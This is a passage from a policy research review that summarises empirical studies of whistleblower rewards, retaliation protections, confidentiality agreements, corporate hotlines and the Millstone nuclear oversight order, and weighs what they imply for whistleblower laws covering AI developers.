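The SEC programme was much better known, but it applied to every listed company at once, which left no obvious comparison group. In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Berger and Lee (2022) used companies that were already exposed to a state act rewarding whistleblowers, since the programme should have changed their behaviour less. Among companies without earlier exposure, the estimated probability of fraud fell by 12 to 22 per cent relative to this group, depending on the statistical model. If the programme also reduced fraud at the comparison companies, its full effect was larger.

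Lee's dissertation had made the same comparison with fewer companies and found a fall of 7.3 per cent. Philip Berger supervised that dissertation, so the two studies are more like successive versions of one project than independent confirmation. Both found a fall, but its size evidently depends a good deal on which companies are included and how the model is built.

How much fraud the programme prevented also depends on how much there was. Berger and Lee use an outside estimate that 11.2 per cent of large listed companies are committing fraud at any given time. A reduction of 17 per cent, the middle of their range, would mean the programme stopped 1.9 per cent of large companies from committing fraud. The same reduction in the 0.37 per cent rate behind the F-score would be 0.06 percentage points, about a thirtieth as much. The larger figure is right only if undetected fraud fell in the same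 proportion as fraud the SEC catches.

Wiedman and Zhu (2023), in *The deterrent effect of the SEC Whistleblower Program*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They described an earlier version in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting*. They estimated each company's normal accruals from its cash flows, revenue and equipment, and treated the remainder as a sign of aggressive accounting. In data from 2006 to 2014, this remainder fell by about 11 per cent after the programme began.

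Over those years, American companies improved significantly more than Canadian ones. American health care companies, which had long faced whistleblowers under the False Claims Act, showed no significant change. Among 224 companies with ratings for their internal reporting systems, those with weaker systems improved more. A before-and-after comparison alone would be unconvincing, because those years also included a financial crisis and the rest of the Dodd-Frank Act, but it is hard to think of another reform that would produce all three patterns.

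### Could better concealment produce the same numbers?

The fall in the F-score is evidence against the simplest version of defensive secrecy, in which managers responded to the SEC programme only by telling fewer people about a fraud. If they had done only that, the invented sales would still have been in the accounts as receivables, and the score would not have changed.

A manager could, however, switch to a kind of fraud that the score doesn't pick up, because the formula is based on frauds that the SEC had caught. Lee found that receivables and soft assets accounted for about 80 per cent of the fall. An honest company would correct these items, but a dishonest one would also tidy them up first, because auditors look there. Lee's state-law study ends the year before the F-score was published, so managers could hardly have been gaming the score itself, but they didn't need the formula to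 know that swollen receivables look bad.

Lee has a reply to the worry that the score reflects only detectable frauds. More tips should raise the chance that regulators catch a fraud, so if detected fraud falls anyway, total fraud must have fallen too. But this assumes that managers don't get better at hiding fraud. Suppose again that 10 per cent of companies commit fraud and regulators catch 30 per cent of them, or 3 per cent of all companies. If managers' precautions cut the chance of detection to 25 per cent, regulators catch only 2.5 per cent of all companies. Detected fraud falls by 17 per cent, even though just as many companies commit fraud as before.

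Other evidence from the same studies is mixed. Lee found no drop in sales growth or market share after companies became exposed, so the score probably did not fall merely because they had become more cautious in business. Lee also found that audit fees fell by 5 per cent under the state acts, and suggested that better internal controls had left auditors with less to do. But Berger and Lee's later study found no significant effect of the SEC programme on audit fees, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Berger teaches.

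Wiedman and Zhu report that companies disclosed fewer weaknesses in their internal controls, including their ethics hotlines, after the programme began. Companies report these weaknesses themselves, so the drop could mean that controls improved or that companies became less open about problems. None of these studies measured who knew what inside a company. Other researchers have studied how listed companies moved information under the same programme, which is a more direct test.

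Profits from insider trading are harder to disguise, because the stock market sets the price after the trade. Executives, directors and other senior insiders have to report when they buy or sell their own company's shares. If their purchases regularly precede a rise in the price, they are probably using private information. *The Deterrent Effect of Whistleblowing on Insider Trading* (Raleigh, 2023) tested whether the SEC programme made insiders' purchases less profitable.

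Raleigh needed to find companies that the programme would affect more than others. One sign was that a company had lobbied against it. An earlier study by Baloria, Marquardt and Wiedman had found that these companies had weaker internal reporting systems than comparable companies, although lobbyists argued that the programme would undermine good systems. The table gives estimates from the 2020 version of Raleigh's study of how much insiders' average daily return over the 180 days after a purchase fell relative to that of other insiders.

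| Companies that the programme should affect more | Fall in daily return (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Lobbied against the programme | 0.06 |
| Belonged to an industry with substantial lobbying | 0.10 |
| Had a weak internal whistleblower system | 0.03 |
| Share price rose around the programme's adoption | 0.06 |
| Lobbied and had a weak internal system | 0.08 |
| Lobbied and had a strong internal system | No significant fall |

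Over 180 days, even 0.06 points a day adds up to several per cent of the money invested. Insiders also became less likely to sell shares shortly before bad news. But an insider could still pass a tip to a friend, whose trades would not be in the data. The hedge fund manager Raj Rajaratnam, who paid a $92.1 million penalty after a whistleblower helped the SEC, had built his scheme on a network of such tips. Raleigh's results therefore show that insiders made less money in their own names, but not that they stopped using what they knew.

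### Protection without payment

All the studies of new laws so far involve rewards. Sarbanes-Oxley would be the natural test of protection without rewards, but it covered all listed companies at once and also changed their governance and internal-control reporting. Lee doubts that its protection was enough to make employees risk their careers. Berger and Lee found that the state acts deterred more fraud where whistleblowers stood to gain more, so rewards apparently explain part of the effect.

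The best evidence on protection alone comes from workplace safety. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, studied large increases in unemployment benefits. These benefits don't reward reporting, but they reduce the financial harm of being fired, which is one of the worst things an employer can do to a whistleblower. When benefits rose, employees filed more safety complaints with the regulator, which found more violations and imposed more penalties. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations.

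This supports the first step of the deterrence prediction, that staff who fear retaliation less will report more. The additional violations suggest that at least some of the extra complaints had merit. But they don't show whether workplaces became safer, because inspectors may have been finding more of the existing hazards, or there may have been more hazards to find.

*Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) measured injuries directly. American employers can normally dismiss a worker for any reason. From the 1970s, courts in one state after another ruled that employers could not fire workers for reporting wrongdoing or claiming compensation for an injury. By 1990, 42 states had adopted some form of this exception. The timing depended largely on which cases happened to reach a willing judge, so states are unlikely to have adopted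 the exception because their workplaces were already getting safer.

In the states that adopted the exception, serious injuries fell by 11 to 13 per cent relative to other states. Johnson and colleagues mainly measured these by counting OSHA inspections that followed a death or an accident that put at least three workers in hospital. Employers might not report such accidents, and frightened employers might have more reason not to. But the study also used state authorities' separate count of workplace deaths, which are far harder to hide, and these fell by about 12 per cent. This is probably the strongest evidence in the literature that protection can change what employers do as well as what they report.

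The protections had more effect when employers stood to lose more money. Under the court-made exception, a dismissed worker could win punitive damages, which have no fixed upper limit. State whistleblower statutes usually allowed only compensation for actual losses, and their average effect was smaller and changed with the statistical method. The statutes that did allow punitive damages reduced injuries more. The exception also had more effect in unionised workplaces, where workers were more likely to know about it and had help in using it.

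Whistleblowing can't explain the whole effect, because the exception also protected injured workers who claimed compensation. Such claims raise an employer's insurance premiums, which gives the employer a reason to prevent accidents even if nobody calls a regulator. Laws that protected only compensation claims had no measurable effect on injuries, but they also had the weakest penalties, so the comparison can't show whether whistleblowing mattered more.

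*Safe to Talk, Safe to Work* (Bozos and colleagues) found a similar pattern for laws that make it harder to silence critics with lawsuits, which also didn't pay people for reports. Injuries fell at sites in states that adopted these laws, compared with the same company's sites elsewhere, and fell more where the laws were stronger.

### How far this carries over to AI companies

The accounting studies cover a setting unusually favourable to deterrence. False accounts are illegal, penalties run to millions of dollars, and whistleblowers can expect a share. Most AI statutes protect staff without paying them, and much of the dangerous conduct they might report is lawful. The 12 to 22 per cent from the SEC programme is therefore not a reliable forecast for such a law.

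The workplace studies are a closer match because they concern physical danger and protection without rewards. They suggest that an AI law could work without rewards if employers stand to lose enough by retaliating. But punitive damages that would deter a small factory might not deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Another difference is that an AI company can often restrict a worrying test result to a few people, while an employer can't hide a missing guard from the workers who use the machine. That employer has to fix the machine, pay for the accidents or threaten the workers, and the courts had made threats expensive. The fall in injuries is therefore evidence of what protection does when secrecy is impractical, and it may overstate what protection would do where secrecy is easy.

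Rewards might help, but they can also make employees wait. In an experiment with office workers and managers, Scheetz and Wall found that knowing about the Dodd-Frank rules appeared to increase people's intention to delay a report. Some seemed unsure whether the $1 million threshold for a reward applied to the size of the fraud or to the penalty. An employee who believes a fraud must grow before it qualifies for a reward has a reason to wait. A few months' delay could matter far more with a dangerous AI model than with false accounts.

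Employees also have to know about a whistleblower law for it to deter their managers. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, note that staff are often unaware of regulators' whistleblower programmes or doubt that anyone will investigate their tips. Ignorance is probably less of an obstacle at frontier AI developers than at an average company, because their employees are well informed and the recent disputes at OpenAI were widely publicised. Doubt about whether a regulator would act on a tip may be a larger obstacle.

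Nobody is likely to repeat these studies on AI developers. Lee's analysis of the state acts used 18,543 sets of annual accounts. Five years of data on ten frontier developers would provide only 50 observations, and researchers couldn't calculate a comparable score because AI companies don't publish anything as uniform as a balance sheet. A law could therefore reduce dangerous conduct by a fifth without any statistical test detecting it.

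Another problem is how long companies take to respond. Injuries fell within about a year of the court rulings, but the companies in Lee's study took two to three years to change their accounts. The AI Futures Project guesses that AI companies typically announce a new capability within months. If AI companies respond to a new law as slowly as the companies Lee studied, they could develop and release several generations of models before the law has much effect on how they do so.

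## How listed companies moved information and bought silence

A foreign company with American offices can make itself harder to report by doing its accounting outside the United States. Accountants are well placed to notice false accounts, and the SEC can compel testimony from one in New York far more easily than from one abroad. American protection against retaliation mostly covers people who work in the United States, and in some countries an employee who sends sensitive information to a foreign regulator risks prosecution.

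*Whistleblowing and Regulatory Arbitrage in Labor* (Lin, Song and Wang, 2025) tested whether companies did this after the SEC's whistleblower programme began. It covers 2,615 listed companies from 2005 to 2015, all headquartered abroad with operations in the United States. The programme applied to 965 of them because they had registered securities with the SEC. The other 1,650 had not, so they served as the comparison group.

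### Where foreign companies hired their accountants

Lin and colleagues used employment records from Revelio Labs, which compiles professional profiles, to calculate the share of each company's accountants who were in the United States. They counted bookkeepers, payroll clerks and financial analysts as accountants. The average share was 22.8 per cent. At the registered companies, it fell from 26.3 per cent before the programme to 23.6 per cent afterwards, while at the comparison companies it fell from 22.3 to 21.0 per cent.

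The registered companies were much larger than the comparison companies, so Lin and colleagues gave more weight to those with similar sales, profitability and number of foreign offices. They also allowed for trends in each home country and industry. The table shows how the registered companies then changed relative to the others.

| Share located in the United States | Relative change (percentage points) | Statistically significant? |
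|---|---|---|
| All accountants | −1.6 | Yes |
| Newly hired accountants | −2.1 | Yes |
| Departing accountants | −1.3 | Only weakly |
| Other employees | −0.4 | No |
| Sales | −0.3 | No |

The fall of 1.6 points is 7 per cent of the average share, or roughly two of the about 26 accountants each registered company had in the United States. The effect is small but specific to accountants. The companies sold as much in the United States as before, employed about the same share of their other staff there and bought as many American businesses.

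Listed companies shrank their accounting teams by hiring less, and kept the accountants they already had, especially senior ones. Managers who feared whistleblower reports would have good reason to do this, because a laid-off accountant knows the company's secrets and no longer owes it loyalty, and a new recruit would learn those secrets before becoming loyal. Managers who only wanted to save on salaries would be unlikely to keep their most expensive accountants.

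Ordinary offshoring could also explain the fall, since companies often move routine accounting to cheaper countries. But the comparison companies could do that too, and the two groups followed similar trends until Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010. The fall was also concentrated in companies with more to lose from a whistleblower's report or more to gain from moving work abroad. Companies that did more of their business in corrupt countries cut the American share by about 2.8 points, while the rest showed no significant change. The result was similar for companies with no presence in any country whose regulator had agreed to share evidence with the SEC.

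Corrupt countries tend to have low wages, so offshoring could also explain this pattern. It is harder for offshoring to explain why registered companies favoured their home country for new jobs when that country was corrupt or had no evidence-sharing agreement. A company looking only for cheap labour would have no reason to prefer home to an equally cheap country elsewhere.

If more people outside the United States created professional profiles over the decade, the American share in the data would have fallen even if no company had changed its hiring. It would have fallen most at companies with many foreign offices, and the registered companies had about four times as many as the others. However, growth in profiles should also have lowered the American share of engineers and sales staff, which hardly changed. The result also held when Lin and colleagues left out countries where few educated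 workers use LinkedIn.

Another reform that affected only SEC-registered companies could have caused the change. Lin and colleagues checked two candidates, a new SEC unit for foreign bribery and a 2012 law that relaxed the rules for smaller companies, and neither explained it. The rest of the Dodd-Frank Act is harder to rule out because it dates from the same month as the rewards.

Changes in the accounts suggest that this was more than a reshuffle. The registered companies' F-scores rose by 0.032 relative to the comparison group, on a scale where 1 is average, and by more among companies that relied heavily on American sales. Meanwhile, the share of company-years with an SEC investigation under way fell from 2.05 per cent before the programme to 0.96 per cent afterwards. That fall could reflect less wrongdoing or fewer witnesses, but fewer witnesses is the likelier reason because the accounts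 got worse. The accounts may also have worsened because accountants who sit far from the business make more honest mistakes.

Two studies of American companies, one by Berger and Lee and one by Wiedman and Zhu, found instead that accounts improved under the same programme. American companies have to keep most of their accountants in the United States and can't easily put them out of the SEC's reach. Foreign companies from the best-regulated countries behaved more like American ones. They didn't reduce the American share of their accountants, and their F-scores appear to have fallen. The programme most likely deterred fraud at companies that couldn't easily hide it and encouraged secrecy at those that could, as in the shortcut example.

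The study also eases the worry that better concealment explains the lower F-scores in the deterrence findings. The companies that removed potential witnesses ended up with higher scores, which shows that the score can rise while a company is becoming more secretive. This doesn't rule out more skilful concealment at American companies.

Lin's CV (2026) lists the study, now titled *Whistleblowing and Accountant Arbitrage*, as under major revision at the *Journal of Accounting Research*, so the journal has not yet accepted it and the numbers may still change. The study also measures where accountants work, which is only a proxy for what they know, but it is the closest thing in this literature to a direct observation of defensive secrecy. A frontier AI developer with offices in several countries could relocate the team that tests its models in the same way.

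### Bad news that comes out all at once

Managers can keep information from investors as well as from staff. Fung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Negative Externality of Whistleblower Protection Legislation for Investor Welfare*, studied companies in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but left out American legislation. Shares became more prone to sudden crashes in countries that adopted whistleblower protection than in countries that did not.

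Researchers use share price crashes as a sign of withheld bad news because such news often comes out all at once. Suppose a company has five pieces of bad news in a year, each of which would lower its share price by 4 per cent. If managers announce each one as it arrives, the price falls in five small steps. If they hold all five back until they can no longer hide them, the price drops by about 18 per cent in a day. Good news seldom piles up like this, because managers are happy to announce it. A company that hoards bad news will therefore have an unusual number of large falls without matching large rises. Researchers usually measure this imbalance in weekly returns, after removing market-wide movements.

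Crash risk falls when oversight improves, as this account predicts. *Corporate board reforms around the world and stock price crash risk* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2020) found that crash risk fell by about 13 per cent after 41 economies reformed their company boards, and by more at companies whose managers had been least accountable to shareholders.

Fung and colleagues report several findings that don't fit well with the idea that share prices crash more often after a whistleblower law because the law is working and employees are exposing frauds that managers had hidden for years. Crash risk rose more where regulators enforced the law poorly, whereas exposures should be more common where enforcement is good. It also rose more at companies that attracted little market attention and had weak monitoring of other kinds. Share prices became less predictive of companies' future earnings, and earnings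 disappointed investors more often. If the laws had mainly brought hidden facts to light, investors should have become better informed.

Managers may also have had more bad news to hide. Wang, Kim and colleagues found in *Cartelization and Expected Crash Risk* that American companies' expected crash risk rose after foreign countries offered leniency to cartel members who confessed. The increase was larger at companies that were more likely to be colluding. When a law ends a profitable illegal practice, a company's true results may worsen, and managers under pressure may be slow to disclose that. A whistleblower law could likewise reduce both wrongdoing and disclosure.

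Legal protection for outsiders' speech might have the opposite effect. *Freedom of Expression and Stock Price Crash Risk*, by Chen, Li and Li, argues that when courts can quickly dismiss lawsuits meant to silence critics, the public is less afraid to reveal bad news and managers have a harder time hiding it. The effects may differ because managers decide what their employees know but have much less control over what customers and journalists find out.

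Fung and colleagues presented their paper at a conference in July 2026, so it is newer and less settled than the work on American accounting fraud. Both can be right. The F-score detects false figures, and a company can stop inventing sales while becoming slower to warn investors that sales are falling. Crash risk rose only under dedicated laws that covered companies, which is stronger evidence of a link to whistleblowing than a general rise would be. But we can't tell from share prices whether managers also told their own staff less.

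### Options that lose their value if someone talks

Companies can also let employees stay informed but give them a financial reason to keep quiet. A stock option is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed today. An employee with options on 1,000 shares at $20 can make $10,000 if the shares trade at $30. If a report of false accounts sends the price down to $18, the options are worth nothing. This incentive works even if the employee hasn't agreed to stay silent and doesn't know why the company granted the options.

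*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examined stock options granted to ordinary staff at 663 companies that shareholders had sued over misreporting. The companies granted options averaging 2.49 per cent of their shares while the misreporting lasted, compared with 1.62 per cent at comparison companies. Among the misreporting companies, those with no employee whistleblower had granted 2.44 per cent, and those with one 1.37 per cent.

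Fortune (2017) reports a smaller gap between misreporting companies and others, 14 per cent, probably because that figure adjusts for other differences between them. It also reports that the rate of option grants fell by 32 per cent once the misreporting stopped. The drop is evidence that the grants were linked to the misreporting, because a company that simply liked to pay its staff in options should have kept doing so.

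There are innocent explanations, though. Inflated accounts raise the share price, and staff may be keener to accept options when the shares are doing well. Companies short of cash may be tempted both to misreport and to pay staff in options. Richard Sloan, one of the researchers behind the F-score, called the evidence "largely circumstantial" in a published response, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, and asked for more work to rule out other causes. Options could also discourage reporting without managers intending it, because employees with a stake in the share price may be slower to report.

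The peer-reviewed study, published in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics*, does not test a whistleblower law. The lawsuits date from 1996 to 2011, nearly all before the SEC programme could have had any effect. The study shows that companies had a way to discourage reports, but not that stronger protection led them to use it more. This is consistent with the deterrence findings, since an SEC reward offsets the options' incentive to stay silent. The minimum reward on a $1 million penalty is $100,000, ten times what the employee with $10,000 at stake could lose, although the reward is far less certain.

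AI companies often pay staff partly in equity for ordinary reasons, such as competing for researchers, so the equity alone isn't evidence that they are buying silence. But a researcher whose savings are mostly in the employer's shares has a financial reason to hesitate before blowing the whistle, whatever the company intended.

### Agreements that impede reports to the SEC

Companies can buy silence more explicitly through contracts. SEC Rule 21F-17, in force since August 2011, forbids companies and individuals to obstruct anyone who wants to tell the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Lowenstein Sandler's *SEC Says Language in J.P. Morgan-Affiliate Release Agreements Violates Whistleblower Protections* (2024) describes the exception for certain information connected with a lawyer's representation of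 a client.

The SEC brought its first case over the wording of an agreement in 2015, against the engineering company KBR. KBR had made witnesses in some internal investigations sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter with outsiders without its legal department's approval. The SEC's *Companies Cannot Stifle Whistleblowers in Confidentiality Agreements* (2015) reports no apparent instance of KBR stopping anyone from talking to the regulator. The company still paid $130,000, because the wording alone might have discouraged people from reporting.

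SandRidge Energy's agreements went further, barring departing employees from taking part in government investigations or revealing anything that might embarrass the company. SandRidge paid $1.4 million in 2016 in a case that also involved the firing of an internal whistleblower, according to Christine Day, a legal editor at EverFi. By the end of the 2023 fiscal year, the SEC had brought 21 actions under the rule, according to the law firm Phillips & Cohen.

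Penalties have varied widely. The hedge fund D. E. Shaw paid $10 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan’s ‘Eye-Opening’ Penalty Signals SEC Whistleblower Focus*. In January 2024, a J.P. Morgan subsidiary paid the SEC $18 million over agreements with clients. In September 2024, the SEC penalised seven companies at once, with fines from $19,500 to $1.39 million, according to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s Latest Enforcement Sweep*.

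In the most recent case, the SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), about 148 departing employees of the shoe retailer signed agreements in return for severance pay. The agreements expressly allowed them to go to the SEC but made them give up any reward for doing so. Berger and Lee found that larger potential rewards were associated with more deterrence, so a waiver like this could remove much of the programme's effect while leaving the right to report intact. Foot Locker paid $148,000, or about $1,000 per agreement. It had begun to phase out the clause before the SEC contacted it. Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) notes that this was the first action under the rule since Paul Atkins became the SEC's chair.

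Some of these contracts were probably not written in response to whistleblower laws. Foot Locker's waiver covered proceedings by any government agency, including the one that handles workplace discrimination, and looks like standard text that a lawyer reused for years. Broad confidentiality agreements are much older than the SEC programme. The cases show that many companies' agreements discouraged reports, but not how many managers intended this. The SEC knew of nobody at Foot Locker who had kept quiet because of the waiver.

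The rule seems to change contracts. Lawyers told Bloomberg Law that the cases had led a number of companies to revise theirs. That fits the milder version of deterrence, in which companies tidy up their compliance. But the rule covers only reports to the SEC about securities law, so it would help an AI researcher with a safety concern only if the company had also misled investors. The rule applied to Foot Locker's severance pay, but OpenAI's exit agreements, which put equity at risk, raised a wider question about speech to anyone, not only to the SEC.

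### When non-disclosure agreements lost their force

It is hard to judge from enforcement cases whether such contracts keep people quiet, because an employee who stays silent leaves no record. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) instead examines what happened when the contracts became weaker.

Non-disclosure agreements bind an estimated 57 per cent of American employees. In a collection of contracts from trade secret lawsuits, 97 per cent covered everything the employer considered confidential, and 40 per cent made no exceptions, even for facts already public. After the #MeToo movement, California, New Jersey and Illinois passed laws that stopped employers from using these agreements to suppress information about misconduct. The laws took effect between January 2019 and January 2020 and did not change trade secret protections.

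Holstead and colleagues compared press coverage of companies headquartered in those states with coverage of companies elsewhere, from 2018 to 2021. After the laws, the business press published more about companies in those states. The extra articles were about legal trouble, social responsibility and crime, while financial news did not change. This is what one would expect if the laws freed people to talk about misconduct but not about business secrets. The coverage also became more negative, and investors reacted to it more strongly, so it contained information that was new to them.

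More of the articles also cited employees or anonymous sources, which makes it more likely that staff caused the change. But journalists might have covered Californian companies more in those years for other reasons, and the study has only one year of data from before the first law. Comparing companies within the same industry and quarter addresses part of this problem, but it can't rule out the effect of a scandal or protest centred on one state.

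The increase came from companies with many employees. In a large workforce, more people know about any given problem, so a manager who wants to punish a leak has more suspects. For the same reason, a manager who can no longer rely on a contract might try to reduce the number who know. Holstead and colleagues did not test whether this happened, and two or three years may be too short for companies to change who knows what.

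The study, a working paper from April 2025, supports the first step of the deterrence prediction for reports to journalists, which most whistleblower laws don't cover. It can't show whether the companies behaved better afterwards.

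## Internal reporting at companies, nuclear plants and Boeing

When the SEC proposed rules for its whistleblower programme in November 2010, companies warned that employees who could win millions from the SEC would stop ringing company hotlines, and managers would lose their early warning of trouble. Baloria, Marquardt and Wiedman analysed the comments the SEC received and found that all 283 corporate respondents who addressed the point objected to letting employees go straight to the SEC, while 75 of 76 individuals supported it. The SEC adopted the rules in May 2011 by three votes to two. They allowed a larger reward for employees who tried internal reporting first, but did not make it compulsory.

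But the companies that lobbied already had weaker internal channels. Baloria and colleagues scored each company's code of ethics on how effective its reporting programme looked, how independent the people receiving reports were, and how well it protected staff. The lobbying companies were more likely to direct reports to management and less likely to direct them to the board's audit committee or an outside hotline. They had also faced more accusations of retaliation.

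Investors apparently did not share the companies' fears. On days when the SEC programme became more likely, shares in the companies that lobbied did better than those of similar companies, especially if their internal reporting programmes were weak. But a code of ethics doesn't show how well a hotline works in practice, and a company with a poor hotline could still be right that the SEC programme would make it worse.

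SEC figures suggest that most employees still try the company first. *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020) cites a 2018 SEC figure that 83 per cent of whistleblowers had already raised their concern internally. The figure covers only employees who won awards, a small group with unusually good tips and a financial reason to mention any internal report. There is no comparable figure from before the programme, so the share may once have been higher. The figure is also only partly reassuring for companies, because these employees went to the SEC after the company's response had failed to satisfy them.

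### Two million hotline reports

Better evidence comes from the hotline company NAVEX, which gave Stubben and Welch access to its records. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), they analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed American companies. About 55 per cent concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 8 per cent workplace safety, and only 0.7 per cent accounting.

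Accounting reports made up a smaller share of internal reports after the Dodd-Frank Act created the SEC's whistleblower rewards. Companies had predicted this, but a fall in accounting fraud could also explain it, and Berger and Lee found such a fall. The share would also shrink if employees reported more of everything else. Stubben and Welch found no sign that companies with busier hotlines had more or fewer reports to regulators, though one might expect fewer if the two channels competed for the same employees.

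They also found that a busy hotline is a good sign. Their 2018 post on CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, gives estimates from an earlier version of the study, which covered just over 900 companies. The table compares companies whose hotline use differs by one standard deviation. If use followed a bell curve, that would be the gap between an average company and one whose hotline is used more than those of about five in six companies.

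| Outcome at the company with the busier hotline | Following year | Following three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total settlements | 8.9% less | 20.4% less |

The published version also found fewer and smaller government fines. Serious misconduct cannot explain the result, because if it drove both reports and lawsuits, companies with more reports should have had more lawsuits. Good management could explain it, since a company that encourages complaints probably also trains its supervisors and settles grievances early, and might have few lawsuits even without a hotline. Stubben and Welch compared companies without an event that pushed some of them to use their hotlines more, so they could not separate the effect of hotline use from that of good management.

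Companies with more aggressive accounting used their hotlines less. Either hotline use restrained aggressive accounting, or managers at these companies preferred not to promote their hotlines. Stubben and Welch mention that managers might avoid promoting a hotline because its reports form a written record that an opponent in court could demand to see. A manager with this worry can satisfy the law by installing a hotline and never mentioning it to staff.

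### Does anyone answer?

Soltes, who teaches at Harvard Business School, tested the hotlines of 250 companies drawn at random from 685 large and mid-sized American ones. Over two months, he sent them four inquiries, one each about false accounts, a bribe, harassment and discrimination. Each inquiry asked for guidance on what to do, so a company that took its hotline seriously had a reason to reply. He allowed two weeks for each reply.

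A fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, an e-mail address that bounced or a link to the wrong page. About 10 per cent failed to respond in time, which is fewer than critics of hotlines would expect, though large companies are more likely than small ones to have a compliance department.

An earlier version, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), found that 13 per cent of the sample discouraged anonymous reports, typically by urging employees to give their names. This was more common at the companies most in need of a working hotline, those that seemed to have weak financial controls or had recently broken regulations. Companies with weak controls were also more likely to tell the person asking about the bribe to go ahead, without requesting any details.

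A prompt reply does not mean that anyone will investigate. Soltes quotes a forensic auditor at the security company ADT, who wrote that the hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year and that nobody investigated them adequately before 2014. More than seven calls over two years were about a single theft, which cost ADT more than $100,000. The auditor thought acting on the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000. Investigation may not be enough either if punishment is weak. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) reports a laboratory experiment on internal channels where punishment for misconduct was mild and hesitant, which the paper describes as usual in practice.

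American law has required listed companies to have internal reporting channels since 2002, but auditors do not normally check that the channels work, and historically regulators have not either. Soltes proposes that investigators call a company's hotline themselves before giving the company credit for having one. Some of the new statutes require AI developers to set up internal channels, and the same test would be easy to run on these developers because there are so few of them.

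### After an outside allegation

Wilde found that companies misreported less after an employee had complained to the government. Their auditors may be part of the reason. In *Whistleblowing Allegations, Audit Fees, and Internal Control Deficiencies*, Kuang, Lee and Qin studied financial allegations that employees made to federal agencies between 2004 and 2014. Audit fees were higher at the accused companies whether or not the allegation had substance, but only allegations with substance made auditors more likely to declare a company's internal controls deficient.

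Kuang and colleagues also interviewed seven auditors, who said they regularly inspected clients' logs of internal complaints but seldom investigated a complaint in depth while the company was still dealing with it, partly because the company could filter what it told them. An external report gives the auditor a reason to look harder. Some of the higher fee may compensate the auditor for the risk of being sued. But when auditors did more work on the accounts for the year of the allegation, the company was less likely to have to correct them later, which suggests that some of the money paid for real checking.

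Companies also seem to spend more on their own organisation after a whistleblower accuses them. *Can Whistleblowing Improve Organizational Effectiveness?* (Duong, El Ghoul and colleagues, 2025) compared accused companies with similar ones and found that the accused companies increased their investment in organisational capital, which includes training, communication and management systems. The companies that invested more had fewer whistleblowing incidents afterwards.

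Researchers usually estimate organisational capital from a company's overheads, which also rise when the company hires lawyers. Fewer incidents could mean fewer problems or fewer people who know about them. The credibility of the allegation made little difference to how much companies invested. Pressure from employees and long-term shareholders mattered more, as did earlier neglect. This pattern is consistent with companies investing to repair their reputations, though the money may still do some good.

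### Millstone: reactors that could not restart

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made the treatment of whistleblowers a condition of operating the Millstone nuclear station in Waterford, Connecticut. The operator, Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, had known for years that its staff were afraid to raise safety problems. *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998), a paper by a senior NRC official, reports that a company task group had blamed this fear on a lack of trust and respect as early as 1991. Reviews in 1995 and January 1996 found much the same.

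Employees who gave up on the company went to the NRC, which received an average of 42 allegations a year about Millstone over a decade. According to an NRC file with the names removed, one of these employees told a manager in writing that he was dissatisfied with the answers to his concerns about spent fuel and might go to the regulator, which he later did. The NRC confirmed many employees' allegations, cited the company for violations and took enforcement action, but little changed. A Connecticut state advisory council later criticised both the company and the NRC for failing to respond to employees properly.

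In the autumn of 1995, NRC investigators found possible violations in how the station refuelled Unit 1 and cooled its spent fuel, and in March 1996 *Time* magazine put the dispute on its cover. Unit 1 was already down for refuelling, and the company shut the other two reactors in February and March 1996 after finding faults in their safety equipment. In June the NRC ruled that none of the three could restart without a decision by its commissioners.

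In October, the NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996) required the company to produce a plan for dealing with employees' safety concerns and preventing retaliation, and to pay for an independent overseer that the NRC approved. Nobody who had worked on the matters under oversight could join the overseer's team. The team had free access to the site and sent its findings to the NRC and the company at the same time, so managers could not soften them first. Oversight would last until the company had proved by its conduct that the problems were gone.

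The NRC approved Little Harbor Consultants as overseer. Little Harbor interviewed 239 workers in the summer of 1997 and 298 the following February, choosing them from every department. It then rated the company from red to green on four conditions for restarting:

- Employees were willing to raise concerns.
- Managers assessed and resolved them effectively.
- A separate employee concerns programme dealt with whatever managers had not settled.
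- Line managers could find and repair parts of the organisation where people were afraid to speak.

The company increased the staff of its concerns programme from three or four people to about 25, trained supervisors and surveyed workers about their managers. But in July 1997 Little Harbor reported that the programme was not following its own manual and that some employees had lost confidence in it. That summer the company also disciplined two contractors, but later admitted that the discipline was inappropriate and reversed it. Little Harbor investigated, and the company set up a board to review serious disciplinary action before it took effect.

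| Millstone | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns that employees took to the company | 96 | 199 |
| Of those, confirmed by April 1998 | 53 | 109 |
| Allegations to the NRC | 71 | 74 |
| Of those, confirmed by April 1998 | 14 | 10 |

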